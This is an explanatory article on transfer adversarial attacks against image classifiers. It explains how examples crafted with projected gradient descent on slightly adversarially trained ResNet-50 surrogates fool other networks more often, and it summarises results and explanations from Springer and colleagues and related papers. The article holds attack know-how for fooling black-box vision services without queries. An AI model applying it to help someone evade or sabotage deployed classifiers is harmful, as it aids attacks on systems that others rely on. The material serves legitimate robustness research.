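# Slightly adversarially trained surrogate models and transferable adversarial examples

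## Transfer attacks, surrogate models and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The model is typically an image classifier, a neural network that assigns a photograph one label from a fixed list. If an attacker adds the right faint pattern to a photograph of a dog, a network that had labelled it correctly may return "bus" with high confidence. Adversarial examples also transfer, meaning that a pattern that works on one network often fools others that have different architectures and training, even if the attacker has never had access to them. How often a pattern transfers depends a good deal on which network the attacker used to develop it. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, found that patterns developed on networks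 trained to withstand very small perturbations transfer more often than those developed on ordinary networks. Researchers have since disagreed about why this happens and how far it holds.

### Why attackers use a surrogate

The efficient way to find an adversarial pattern is to follow the gradient, which shows how to change each colour value in the image so that the network's error grows fastest. Computing the gradient requires the network's weights, which a company that runs a classifier behind a web service does not share. An attacker can still send the service thousands of images and record its answers, but that costs money and may attract attention.

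The attacker can instead craft adversarial examples on a surrogate model, whose weights they have, and then submit them to the target model, the one they want to fool. Some papers call the surrogate the "source" and the target the "destination" or "victim". *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) adopts the strict version of this setting, in which the attacker sends the target no queries while crafting the examples. Good surrogates are easy to find. The usual one is ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network with public weights, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The targets are other convolutional networks and, increasingly, vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words.

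### Counting successes

An untargeted attack succeeds if the target model returns any wrong class, and a targeted attack succeeds only if the model returns a specific class the attacker chose beforehand. For a target model G, an image x with true label y, a perturbation δ and a chosen class t, the transfer success rate is the share of images with G(x + δ) ≠ y for untargeted attacks and G(x + δ) = t for targeted attacks.

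Papers differ on which images they count when measuring attack success. Springer and colleagues count every image, including those the target model misclassifies without any perturbation, and plot that baseline alongside their results. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, count an untargeted attack as successful only if the surrogate and target both classify the clean image correctly and both misclassify the altered one. Awad and colleagues report the target's remaining accuracy, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. If a target model is 75% accurate on clean images, a perturbation with no effect would have a 25% success rate under the first rule and zero under the second.

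*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviews over a hundred transfer attacks and benchmarks them under common settings. A crude one-step attack, a ten-step attack and a ten-step attack with refinements all score between 39% and 41% against one defended target model. Most likely, the model misclassifies about that share of images even without an attack.

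The customary limit on a perturbation is 16/255, so no colour value may change by more than 16 of its 255 steps. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that a perturbation of that size may simply spoil the image, so that many models fail on it even if they share no weakness. They prefer untargeted attacks at 4/255 or targeted attacks at 16/255, because general damage to an image rarely makes a model assign it to one chosen class.

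Targeted transfer is much harder than untargeted transfer. With 1,000 classes, an untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any of 999 wrong answers, while a targeted attack needs one specific answer. In the benchmark, a standard untargeted attack from a ResNet-50 surrogate fools VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on 57.9% of images and a vision transformer on 14.5%. A standard targeted attack succeeds on only 22.8% and 2.4%, even with thirty times as many steps, though the strongest targeted attack in the same benchmark reaches 80.5% and 41.5%. Such figures are hard to compare between papers. Springer and colleagues got 40.0% on VGG-16 with the same targeted loss and an ordinary ResNet-50, but they used different images and tuned the attack differently.

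Targeted transfer is also more informative than untargeted transfer, which is why much of the work on surrogates relies on it. An untargeted success shows only that the perturbation made the target model misclassify the input. Springer and colleagues argue that when a pattern that pushes the surrogate towards "bus" also pushes the target towards "bus", this is hard to explain unless the two networks rely on similar information and use it in the same way.

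### Projected gradient descent

Most of these attacks are variants of projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to attack networks and to train them. An untargeted attack that may change each colour value by at most ε runs like this:

1. Start from the image, or from a random point within the allowed distance of it.
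2. Compute the surrogate's loss, a number that is large when the surrogate gives the true class a low probability, and the gradient of that loss with respect to every colour value.
3. Move every value by a small fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss. Only the sign of each gradient entry matters, so all values move by the same amount.
4. Project: return any value that has strayed more than ε from its original to the edge of the allowed range, and any value that is no longer a valid colour to the nearest valid one.
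5. Go back to step 2, a set number of times.

In symbols, with f for the surrogate and Π for the projection:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign ∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y) )

A targeted attack replaces y with the target class t and subtracts the step, so that the loss for t falls. Typical settings are a step size of 1.6/255, with 10 steps for an untargeted attack and 300 for a targeted one.

The plain version overfits to the surrogate. In the benchmark of Wang, Ge and colleagues it fools ResNet-50 itself on 99.6% of images, VGG-16 on 36.5% and a vision transformer on 7.5%. Transfer attacks therefore add to it, and four additions recur:

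- Momentum, from Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*: each step follows a decaying sum of past gradients, which steadies the direction and helps the search leave poor local maxima.
- Random input transformations: resize, pad or crop the image at random before computing each gradient, so that the pattern does not depend on exact pixel positions.
- Gradient smoothing: blur the gradient with a small filter, which approximates averaging over many shifted copies of the image.
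- Logit loss: maximise the raw score (the logit) of the chosen class directly, in place of the usual cross-entropy loss.

Targeted results depend heavily on the logit loss. Under cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the chosen class's score is p − 1, where p is the probability that the surrogate gives to that class. After a few steps p is close to 1, so the gradient is close to zero and further steps achieve very little. Under the logit loss the same gradient is always −1, so the pattern can keep improving for hundreds of steps. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) explained this in *On Success and Simplicity* and attributed part of the earlier pessimism about targeted transfer to stopping after 20 steps or fewer. Of the other three additions, random transformations substantially helped targeted transfer by themselves, while momentum or smoothing alone made little difference. Springer and colleagues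 use all four.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts the same attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even on the worst perturbed version of each image:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here E is the average over images x and labels y. The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation no larger than ε that most increases the loss, and projected gradient descent approximates this search for each batch of images. The outer minimisation is the usual weight update, computed on the perturbed images. The search isn't guaranteed to find the true maximum, but Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times for each of several images, from random points around the image, and the final losses for each image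 were close together, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that better maxima are at least hard to find by following gradients.

The limit ε in this formula, the training budget, sets how large a disturbance the model is trained to withstand. At zero, adversarial training is ordinary training. At larger values, the model withstands larger attacks but usually loses accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes, the network of Mądry and colleagues scored 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training with a budget of 8 levels out of 255 per colour value. The adversarially trained network kept 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step attack by an opponent with access to its weights. Adversarial training also takes several times as much computation as ordinary training, because the attack (seven steps in that experiment) must run before each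 weight update. Many later studies, including that of Springer and colleagues, therefore use ready-made robust ImageNet models.

The same CIFAR-10 experiment gave an early hint that the surrogate's training matters. Adversarial examples from a normally trained copy of the network barely lowered the robust model's accuracy, to 86.0%, while examples from a second adversarially trained copy lowered it to 64.2%.

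### Two budgets and two norms

The training budget is easy to confuse with the attack budget, which is the largest perturbation the attacker may add to an image. Papers write both as ε. The two budgets need not be similar in size, and in the work on slightly robust surrogates they differ greatly.

Attack budgets and training budgets are often measured in different norms. Attack budgets mostly use the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value, so every value can change by the full budget at once. Training budgets on ImageNet often use the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a larger change to one value leaves less for the others. An L2 budget of 0.1, for example, allows a change of about 25 grey levels in one colour value and none elsewhere, or a tiny change in every value.

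A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size for ImageNet models, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, each running from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, or grey levels. If every value changes by the same amount c, the L2 norm of the change is c × √150,528, or about 388c. For c = 16/255, the norm is 24.3, about 240 times a training budget of 0.1. A budget of 0.1 spread evenly changes each value by 0.1/388, or 0.07 of a grey level, which is too small for an ordinary image file to record.

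| Budget | L2 norm, if every value changes equally | Grey levels per value |
|---|---|---|
| Training, L2 norm 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Training, L2 norm 1 | 1 | 0.66 |
| Training, L2 norm 3 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Training, L∞ norm 4/255 | 6.1 | 4 |
| Attack, L∞ norm 16/255 | 24.3 | 16 |

People who want an ImageNet model that resists attack typically train it with a budget such as L2 norm 3 or L∞ norm 4/255, which makes it strongly robust. A slightly robust model is trained with a far smaller budget. Springer and colleagues compared surrogates trained with ten budgets, from 0 to 5 in the L2 norm, using a fixed attack budget of 16/255. Even their most robust surrogate had trained on perturbations about a fifth as large as the attack allowed.

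The even spread is only a rough measure, because the perturbations in adversarial training concentrate where they do the most harm. It also depends on image size. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the same L2 budget of 0.1 comes to nearly half a grey level per value, seven times as much as on ImageNet. An L2 training budget from one dataset is therefore a poor guide to the right budget for another.

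### Robust and non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual account of what a model loses when it becomes robust. It defines a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, and calls a feature useful if that number correlates with the true class. A useful feature is robust if the correlation survives the worst small perturbation, and non-robust if a small perturbation can remove or reverse it. Ordinary training uses both kinds because it rewards anything that predicts the label, while adversarial training discourages reliance on non-robust features. To show that non-robust features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until an ordinary model assigned it to another, randomly chosen class, then relabelled it with that class. The new labels looked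 plainly wrong to a person, but a new model trained only on these images still classified 63.3% of the normal test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. On this view, adversarial examples transfer because networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features. Consistent with this, when five architectures were trained on a relabelled set of this kind, those that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the original model's adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that every adversarial example works this way. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes a class of "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights and make no direct use of non-robust features.

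## The finding that slightly robust models make better surrogates

If adversarial examples transfer because networks learn similar non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues proposed, then adversarial training should make a network a worse surrogate, since it teaches the network to rely less on those features. Some early results supported this prediction and others contradicted it. None of them compared different perturbation budgets for the training, although the effect turned out to depend on the budget.

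### Adversarially trained surrogates before 2021

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) reported an early measurement in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They trained two networks of the same kind to read handwritten digits, one normally and one adversarially, and attacked each with a single gradient step. The ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of the examples crafted on the adversarially trained network, which misclassified 19.6% of the examples crafted on the ordinary one. These figures don't establish which network is the better surrogate, because a fair test would use the same target for both, and the ordinary network was much easier to fool. It misclassified 89.4% of the examples crafted on itself, compared with 17.9% for the adversarially trained network.

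Mądry and colleagues compared an adversarially trained surrogate with an ordinary one on CIFAR-10, and the adversarially trained surrogate did far worse. Their target was a small ordinary network that classified 92.7% of clean images correctly. Adversarial examples from another ordinary copy of the network reduced its accuracy to 6.6%, while examples from an adversarially trained copy reduced it only to 71.8%. The pattern was the same for wider networks. Mądry and colleagues concluded that training against a stronger attack makes adversarial examples transfer less.

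Part of the reason is probably that the attack often failed on the surrogate itself. The training and attack budgets were both 8/255, so the surrogate had been trained against almost exactly this attack, and it classified about half of the perturbed images correctly. A perturbation that fails on the network it was made for is unlikely to fool another.

Some attackers nevertheless included robust networks among their surrogates. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes a 2017 contest in which one team seems to have crafted its examples on a group of networks that included two adversarially trained ones. With an attack budget of 16/255, the examples also fooled networks outside the group: two adversarially trained ones on 62.8% and 58.1% of images, and an ordinary one on 91.7%. The group also included several ordinary networks, so these figures do not show how much the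 robust ones contributed.

The clearest early success was in face recognition, where *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) presented a tool that adds faint patterns, or "cloaks", to people's photographs before they post them online. The tool searches for a cloak that makes a face-recognition network's features for the photograph resemble those of someone else. If a company trains its own recogniser on the cloaked photographs, the recogniser learns the wrong features for that person and fails to recognise them in ordinary photographs.

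The user does not know which network the company will train, so the tool needs a surrogate. Cloaks made with ordinary surrogates lost much of their effect when the company used a different network. Shan and colleagues took from *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis et al., 2018) the idea that patterns transfer better if they come from models that react less to small changes in the input. They trained each of their four face networks for ten more epochs (passes through the training images), this time adversarially. Cloaks from the retrained networks protected the user at least 95% of the time in every combination of surrogate, company network and dataset they tried.

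They also tested three commercial services with photographs of one of the paper's own authors, uploading 50 cloaked pictures and then asking each service to identify 32 ordinary ones:

| Service | Misidentified, cloaks from an ordinary surrogate (%) | Misidentified, cloaks from an adversarially trained surrogate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure Face | 100 | 100 |
| Amazon Rekognition | 34 | 100 |
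| Face++ | 0 | 100 |

Shan and colleagues compared two surrogates directly against the same targets, and the difference on Amazon and Face++ was very large, though it comes from one person's face. Cloaks also differ from ordinary transfer attacks because they corrupt a model's training data, while an adversarial example fools a model that is already trained. The study did not vary the adversarial training budget, so its results don't show whether slight robustness would have worked as well as strong robustness, or better.

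### The February 2021 experiment

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, did vary it. The paper appeared in February 2021 and is mostly about the hypothesis that non-robust features are entangled with robust ones. One subsection uses transfer attacks to test something the hypothesis seemed to imply.

The first experiment used ResNet surrogates adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with a range of small L2 budgets. Adversarial examples were generated on each surrogate with 100 steps of plain projected gradient descent and an L2 attack budget of 2, then tested on ordinary networks with several other architectures. Untargeted attacks gained a little from surrogates with training budgets up to 1/8, and the gain was largest near 1/16. Targeted attacks gained much more. They mostly failed when generated on an ordinary surrogate, but succeeded far more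 often when generated on one with a training budget of about 1/16. The advantage shrank at larger training budgets. A second experiment, with smaller ResNet-20 surrogates and a reduced version of ImageNet (nine groups of animals, 64 by 64 pixels), gave similar curves.

The result is probably compatible with that of Mądry and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, a change of 8/255 in every colour value has an L2 norm of about 1.7, so the two experiments had attack budgets of similar size. But Mądry and colleagues also trained their surrogate with a budget of 8/255, and 1.7 is about 28 times the training budget of 1/16 used for the slightly robust surrogate. The networks and the attacks differed in other ways too, but Mądry and colleagues most likely tested a surrogate far past the point where robustness helps.

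Springer and colleagues wrote that they were not trying to build the strongest possible attack and left that to later work. Their experiment showed that a little adversarial training of the surrogate improves a weak attack on small images. It was still unknown whether it would also improve a strong attack on full-size photographs.

### The ImageNet study

The same three researchers took this up within the year. In *Uncovering Universal Features* (2021), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, they reported that slightly robust surrogates substantially improve targeted attacks, even when the surrogate is a convolutional network and the target is a transformer. They also concluded that slightly robust networks have "universal" features, which tend to overlap with those of all other networks trained on the same data. The full study, *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, followed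 at the end of 2021 at NeurIPS, another leading conference. Its final abstract drops the word "universal", and in the text they claim only an overlap with every network they tested.

The NeurIPS study used ten versions of ResNet-50 as surrogates, trained with L2 budgets of 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 3 and 5. Springer and colleagues took the pretrained weights from *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020). That paper is about transfer learning, the reuse of a trained network for a new task, rather than the transfer of adversarial examples. Its finding was similar in that robust networks, despite lower accuracy on ImageNet, were often the better starting point for a new task.

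One advantage of the borrowed weights is that the ten surrogates differ in their training budget and little else. Salman and colleagues trained all their networks from scratch for 90 epochs with the same settings, and added a three-step attack before each weight update for the robust ones. But there is only one network for each budget, so the results do not show how much two networks with the same budget would differ by chance.

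Springer and colleagues attacked 1,000 images chosen at random from the ImageNet validation set, one from each class. They assigned target classes at random, using each class once and never giving an image its own class. They then ran 300 steps of projected gradient descent on each surrogate, with all four of the usual additions, including the logit loss. The attack budget for the main results was 16/255. If a target model expected a different image size, they rescaled the finished adversarial example to fit.

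The experiments use Zhao and colleagues' recipe, which was already a strong targeted attack, so any gain from the surrogate had to improve on that baseline.

### Results on convolutional targets

The study tabulates results for eight convolutional targets, all ordinary ImageNet networks with public weights. The figures below are the percentage success rates of targeted transfer attacks using the logit loss, for three of the ten surrogates.

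| Target model | Ordinary surrogate | Training budget 0.1 | Training budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 45.9 | 77.2 | 56.1 |
| VGG16 | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 |
| ResNet50V2 | 15.3 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| InceptionV3 | 43.6 | 73.1 | 55.0 |
| MobileNetV2 | 22.9 | 52.5 | 47.2 |
| DenseNet121 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 67.0 |
| NASNetLarge | 60.3 | 81.6 | 58.3 |
| EfficientNetB4 | 39.6 | 68.9 | 53.6 |
| Mean | 43.2 | 72.6 | 57.4 |

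The surrogate trained with a budget of 0.1 outperforms the ordinary one on all eight targets, raising the success rate by an average of 29 percentage points. The gain is largest where the ordinary surrogate did worst. The success rate more than quadruples on ResNet50V2 but rises by only 6 points on DenseNet121, where the ordinary surrogate's examples already succeeded 77.9% of the time. With 1,000 images, chance in which images were chosen can shift a single rate by about 3 points either way, so even the DenseNet121 gain is probably real, and the other gains are far too large to be explained by the choice of images.

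The ordinary surrogate had its lowest success rate on ResNet50V2, although one might expect this revised version of its own architecture to be the easiest target. A similar architecture evidently doesn't guarantee that two ordinary networks share weaknesses.

The study also counts images that the target model had already misclassified. This hardly affects the targeted results, because the model would almost never classify an unperturbed image by chance as the one class out of 1,000 that the attacker drew at random. It matters more for the untargeted results, which the study presents only as graphs, but surrogates with small training budgets still outperform the ordinary surrogate against every convolutional target. However, Springer and colleagues obtained these untargeted results by rescoring the targeted examples, counting any wrong class as a success. An attacker who wanted only an error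 would normally use an untargeted attack.

### The peak near 0.1

Success against all the convolutional targets peaks at about the same training budget, 0.1, and falls beyond it. At a budget of 1, mean success has lost half its gain over the ordinary surrogate. The more robust surrogate is still better than the ordinary one on six of the eight targets, but it is worse on DenseNet121 and NASNetLarge. Success keeps falling at budgets of 3 and 5, the range people use to train ImageNet networks for defence. The peak's position is approximate because the nearest budgets in the study are 0.05 and 0.25, and the best value could lie anywhere between them. It also depends on the loss function and the kind of target. Transformers, CLIP (a network that learned to match images with captions) and adversarially trained targets all became easier to fool with a more robust surrogate, but the best training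 budgets for them were larger than for ordinary convolutional networks.

The clean accuracy of the surrogates helps to rule out one simple explanation. Salman and colleagues report these figures for the ResNet-50 networks:

| Training budget (L2) | Accuracy on clean ImageNet images (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75.80 |
| 0.05 | 75.59 |
| 0.1 | 74.78 |
| 0.25 | 74.14 |
| 0.5 | 73.16 |
| 1 | 70.43 |
| 3 | 62.83 |
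| 5 | 56.13 |

The best surrogate is about one point less accurate than the ordinary one, so better classification doesn't explain why attacks on it transfer better. Accuracy falls much further at large training budgets, which could contribute to the decline in transfer there. Springer and colleagues suggest instead that a network trained with a large budget stops using many of the non-robust features that ordinary targets use, so an attack on it leaves those features unchanged.

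### Changing the surrogate or changing the loss

Most earlier work on transfer had tried to improve the attack and had kept an ordinary surrogate. The study makes it possible to compare the two approaches, because Springer and colleagues ran the attack with three loss functions. Besides cross-entropy and the logit loss, they used a loss from 2020 that combines a measure called Poincaré distance with a triplet term, which pulls the image towards the target class and away from the true one. Averaged over the eight convolutional targets, the targeted success rates in percent are:

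| Loss function | Ordinary surrogate | Training budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.8 | 53.5 |
| Poincaré distance with triplet term | 23.2 | 57.7 |
| Logit | 43.2 | 72.6 |

Compared with using cross-entropy on an ordinary surrogate, switching to the logit loss adds about 30 points, and switching to the slightly robust surrogate adds about 41. Making both changes adds about 60, which is less than the sum of the separate gains but much more than either alone. Cross-entropy on the slightly robust surrogate also beats the best loss on the ordinary one for all eight targets, though by less than a point on DenseNet121.

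An attacker can switch to a slightly robust surrogate without changing the attack, and Springer and colleagues point out that almost any existing attack could use one. They contrast this with the feature distribution attack, an earlier method that trains several extra models for each class the attacker wants to target, so it would need thousands to cover ImageNet. Its published success rates are 43.5% on VGG16, 22.9% on MobileNetV2 and 57.9% on DenseNet121, compared with 78.8%, 52.5% and 84.0% for the slightly robust surrogate with the logit loss. The comparison is loose because the older figures come from that method's own paper, not from a rerun on the same images.

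### How far the 2021 results reach

Every surrogate in the ImageNet study is a ResNet-50, and those in the February paper are also residual networks, so the results cover many targets but essentially one family of surrogates. Springer and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and attributed it to the compute that training requires. For the same reason, they did not craft examples on several slightly robust surrogates at once, although they expected such an ensemble to do better still.

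*Adversarial Pixel Restoration as a Pretext Task for Transferable Perturbations* (2022) provides some evidence from a very different kind of surrogate. It deals with attackers who have only a handful of images, too few to train a normal classifier. Its surrogates are autoencoders, networks that learn to reconstruct an image, and their training includes an adversarial step. Smaller training budgets again gave significantly more transferable examples. Running more attack steps during training, which also makes the surrogate more robust, often made transfer much worse.

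The success rates should not be read as estimates for newer classifiers, because they come from eight convolutional architectures available in 2021, dating from 2014 (VGG16) to 2019 (EfficientNet). The attack budget of 16/255 is also dated. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) says that this budget has become relatively easy for strong attacks and that recent work has moved to 8/255 and even 4/255. Adversarially trained surrogates are still in use, however, and some of that paper's experiments craft examples on an ordinary ResNet-50 together with an adversarially trained one.

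By 2023, Zhang and colleagues were calling this effect "little robustness." They considered it typical of the perplexing observations in transfer research, because it was still unclear why adversarial training with small perturbation budgets produces better surrogates and training with large ones does not.

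## The explanation from shared features

Springer and colleagues already had an explanation in February 2021, when they first saw the effect on small images. It concerns what kind of pattern a non-robust feature responds to, which Ilyas and colleagues had left open. The pattern could be a faint regularity that happens to predict "dog" in the dataset but has nothing to do with dogs. It could also be a fragment of something meaningful, such as the texture of a dog's nose, which predicts "dog" well but can be added or wiped out by a small perturbation. A person who looked at the perturbation alone would see only noise. Springer and colleagues call a non-robust feature entangled if it responds to such a fragment, and they hypothesize that ordinary networks rely on many entangled features.

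### Why fragments would affect transfer

A picture of a dog contains many features that identify it as a dog, and a network can classify dogs accurately using only some of them. Two ordinary networks with different architectures or starting weights may therefore learn different features and still be equally accurate. If one relies on nose texture and the other on fur and ears, a perturbation that alters the nose will fool only the first.

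During adversarial training, a network can't rely on any one fragile fragment because the training attack keeps erasing it, so the network has to respond to larger patterns that contain many fragments. To push such a network towards "dog", an attacker has to add more of a dog to the image, which will probably include some of the fragments that any given ordinary network uses.

On this account, the training budget sets how much the training attack can erase. With a small budget, the attack erases only the most fragile details, which are plausibly also peculiar to a single network. The network still uses the sturdier small patterns that ordinary networks use. With a large budget, the attack erases many of those patterns too, so as the budget grows, transfer would first rise and then fall.

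This explanation has less evidence behind it for the fall in transferability than for the rise. Springer and colleagues describe the loss of small features in very robust networks as speculation. In February they had suggested a slightly different explanation, that adversarial training with large budgets removes accidental patterns in the dataset, which ordinary networks also use.

### An experiment on entanglement

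Springer and colleagues tested the hypothesis by training a classifier that could learn only non-robust features, then evaluating it on images in which only robust features were informative. If the two kinds of feature responded to unrelated patterns, the classifier would do no better than guessing.

They made the training set much as Ilyas and colleagues had made their relabelled one, but they perturbed ten copies of each CIFAR-10 photograph, one toward each class, with an L2 budget of 0.5. Every photograph appeared under all ten labels, so its visible content did not help predict the label.

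The test images came from a procedure that Ilyas and colleagues had introduced. For each test photograph, the procedure takes another photograph at random and alters it by gradient descent, with no limit on how much it can change, until both images produce nearly the same activations in the representation layer of an adversarially trained network. This is the last layer before the class scores, and its activations serve as the network's features. The altered image then gets the first photograph's label. Because the starting photograph is random, anything in the altered image that predicts this label must have come from the adversarially trained network's features.

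One weakness is that an adversarial perturbation may also shift robust features slightly towards its target class, and a classifier could learn from that. As a control, Springer and colleagues trained another classifier on images whose perturbations always targeted the next class in the list. A photograph of class 3 carried the label 4, so a classifier that learned robust features from these images would misclassify normal test images.

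The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10, where guessing scores 10%. Each row is a set of test images made with a different network.

| Training budget (L2) of the network used to make the images | Ordinary classifier | Classifier trained on non-robust features | Control classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.3 | 38.8 | 31.8 |
| 1/32 | 83.7 | 26.2 | 11.3 |
| 1/16 | 79.9 | 23.3 | 11.1 |
| 1/4 | 75.1 | 22.1 | 12.8 |
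| 1/2 | 69.2 | 23.4 | 14.3 |
| 1 | 56.3 | 21.4 | 13.2 |

On images made with adversarially trained networks, the classifier trained on non-robust features scores at least twice the guessing rate. The control beats guessing by only 1 to 4 points in these rows, and by at most 6.6 points at budgets below 1/32. Even a 1-point margin is more than chance would produce with 10,000 test images. Springer and colleagues treat the control's margin as a lower bound, because any robust features the control had learned would lower its score. Entangled features therefore seem to exist, but only a small share of the accuracy can be firmly attributed to them from this experiment.

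On the reduced ImageNet the control did better, scoring 18% to 24%, compared with 11.1% for guessing evenly among the nine groups. However, dogs account for 118 of the 203 original classes that make up those groups. If the test images have the same proportions, a classifier that favoured "dog" could beat 11.1% without recognising anything.

### One-way overlap with ordinary networks

The ordinary classifier's scores are more directly relevant to transfer. Trained on normal photographs, it scored 94.1% on normal test images but only 58.3% on images made with another ordinary network, so the two networks apparently used rather different features. Its score rose to 83.7% on images made with a slightly robust network, trained with a budget of 1/32, and fell to 56.3% at a budget of 1. Ordinary classifiers with other starting weights behaved the same way. On the reduced ImageNet, the scores rose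 from 51.9% to a peak of 76.7%, also at 1/32, then fell to 47.2%. Transfer success on CIFAR-10 follows a similar curve, peaking near 1/16.

The overlap was much weaker in the other direction. A network with a training budget of 1/2 scored 9.9% on images made with an ordinary network, which is no better than guessing, while the ordinary classifier scored 69.2% on images made with a network of that budget. Ordinary networks seem to use many of the features a robust network uses, along with many others. The explanation depends on this asymmetry because it holds that perturbations from a somewhat robust surrogate should work on ordinary targets.

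Poor matching could also explain the fall at large budgets. A robust network's activations are hard to change, so the altered images may never have matched their target photographs. On CIFAR-10 this is unlikely, at least at a budget of 1/2. A network with that budget, presumably the one used to make the images, scored 86.5% on both the altered images and the normal test set, so the match must have been nearly complete. Even so, the ordinary classifier scored 17 points lower. On the reduced ImageNet, a network with a budget of 1 scored 56.0% on the altered images and 82.9% on the normal test set, so poor matching probably accounts for part of the fall there.

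### The representation-transfer test

For the ImageNet study, Springer and colleagues devised a more direct measure. A targeted attack can succeed by changing a few especially vulnerable features, so its success says little about how many features two networks share. They therefore tried to change the whole representation at once:

1. Take a reference image x and a starting image y₀ of a different class.
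2. Record the surrogate's representation of the reference image, F(x).
3. Search for a perturbation δ, with no colour value changing by more than 16/255, that makes the distance ‖F(x) − F(y₀ + δ)‖₂ as small as possible.
4. Put x and y₀ + δ through the target model and compute the cosine between its two representations. A cosine of 1 means that they point in the same direction, and 0 means that they have nothing in common.

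They used 10 reference images and 990 starting images, all from different ImageNet classes, which gave 9,900 pairs for each of the ten ResNet-50 surrogates. The search was the one from their targeted attacks without the gradient smoothing, which made these examples transfer less well. The average cosines for all twelve targets were:

| Target model | Budget 0 | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.5 | Budget 1 | Budget 5 |
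|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 0.462 | 0.594 | 0.572 | 0.543 | 0.404 |
| VGG16 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.520 | 0.486 | 0.333 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.284 | 0.497 | 0.510 | 0.484 | 0.321 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.577 | 0.673 | 0.655 | 0.636 | 0.539 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.431 | 0.517 | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.425 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.672 | 0.726 | 0.706 | 0.679 | 0.584 |
| NASNetLarge | 0.356 | 0.541 | 0.482 | 0.437 | 0.271 |
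| EfficientNetB4 | 0.085 | 0.237 | 0.226 | 0.202 | 0.074 |
| ViT | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.206 | 0.203 | 0.086 |
| LeViT | 0.051 | 0.165 | 0.176 | 0.176 | 0.070 |
| CCT | 0.048 | 0.202 | 0.248 | 0.241 | 0.093 |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.585 | 0.606 | 0.613 | 0.566 |

ViT, LeViT and CCT are vision transformers trained on ImageNet, and the tested version of CLIP is also a transformer. The cosine is higher at a budget of 0.1 than at 0 for every target. It peaks between 0.1 and 0.5 for the convolutional networks and between roughly 0.5 and 1 for the transformers. These ranges are close to the budgets at which targeted attacks on each group work best. At a budget of 5, six of the eight convolutional targets have lower cosines than with the ordinary surrogate.

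Springer and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks share few features, and that attacks between them succeed because of a slight overlap or a few very vulnerable features. DenseNet121 is a partial exception. Its cosine was 0.672 even for the ordinary surrogate, and it was by far the easiest target for ordinary targeted attacks. A slightly robust network, in contrast, overlaps with every ordinary network they tested.

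The cosines can only be compared within a row, because some networks probably give any two photographs fairly similar representations and the study doesn't report the cosine for unperturbed pairs. CLIP has a cosine of 0.529 with the ordinary surrogate, yet targeted attacks from that surrogate fooled it on only 0.4% of images, so most of the 0.529 is probably there before any perturbation. A higher cosine also doesn't mean that a network is easier to fool. At a budget of 0.1, targeted attacks succeed more often on EfficientNetB4 than on MobileNetV2, although its cosine is less than half as large.

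### Similarity between robust networks

Other researchers have compared networks for reasons unrelated to attacks, and their results are easy to misapply here. Most of the evidence is about robust networks resembling one another. The separate claim that slightly robust networks resemble ordinary ones would explain why slightly robust surrogates work on ordinary targets, but a resemblance among robust networks would not.

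The usual similarity measure is linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Put the same images through two networks and record the activations in matrices A and B, with one row per image and one column per neuron, each column shifted to have mean zero. Then

CKA(A, B) = ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ · ‖BᵀB‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1, and it is high when neurons in one network rise and fall together with neurons in the other.

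Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, pointed out that CKA overstates the similarity of networks when it is computed on ordinary photographs, because features tend to occur together in them. Jones gives an example in *a better index of similarity*, an online account of the work. Suppose one network detects cats by their ears and another by their tails. Most photographs of cats contain both, so CKA rates the networks as similar even though they use entirely different features.

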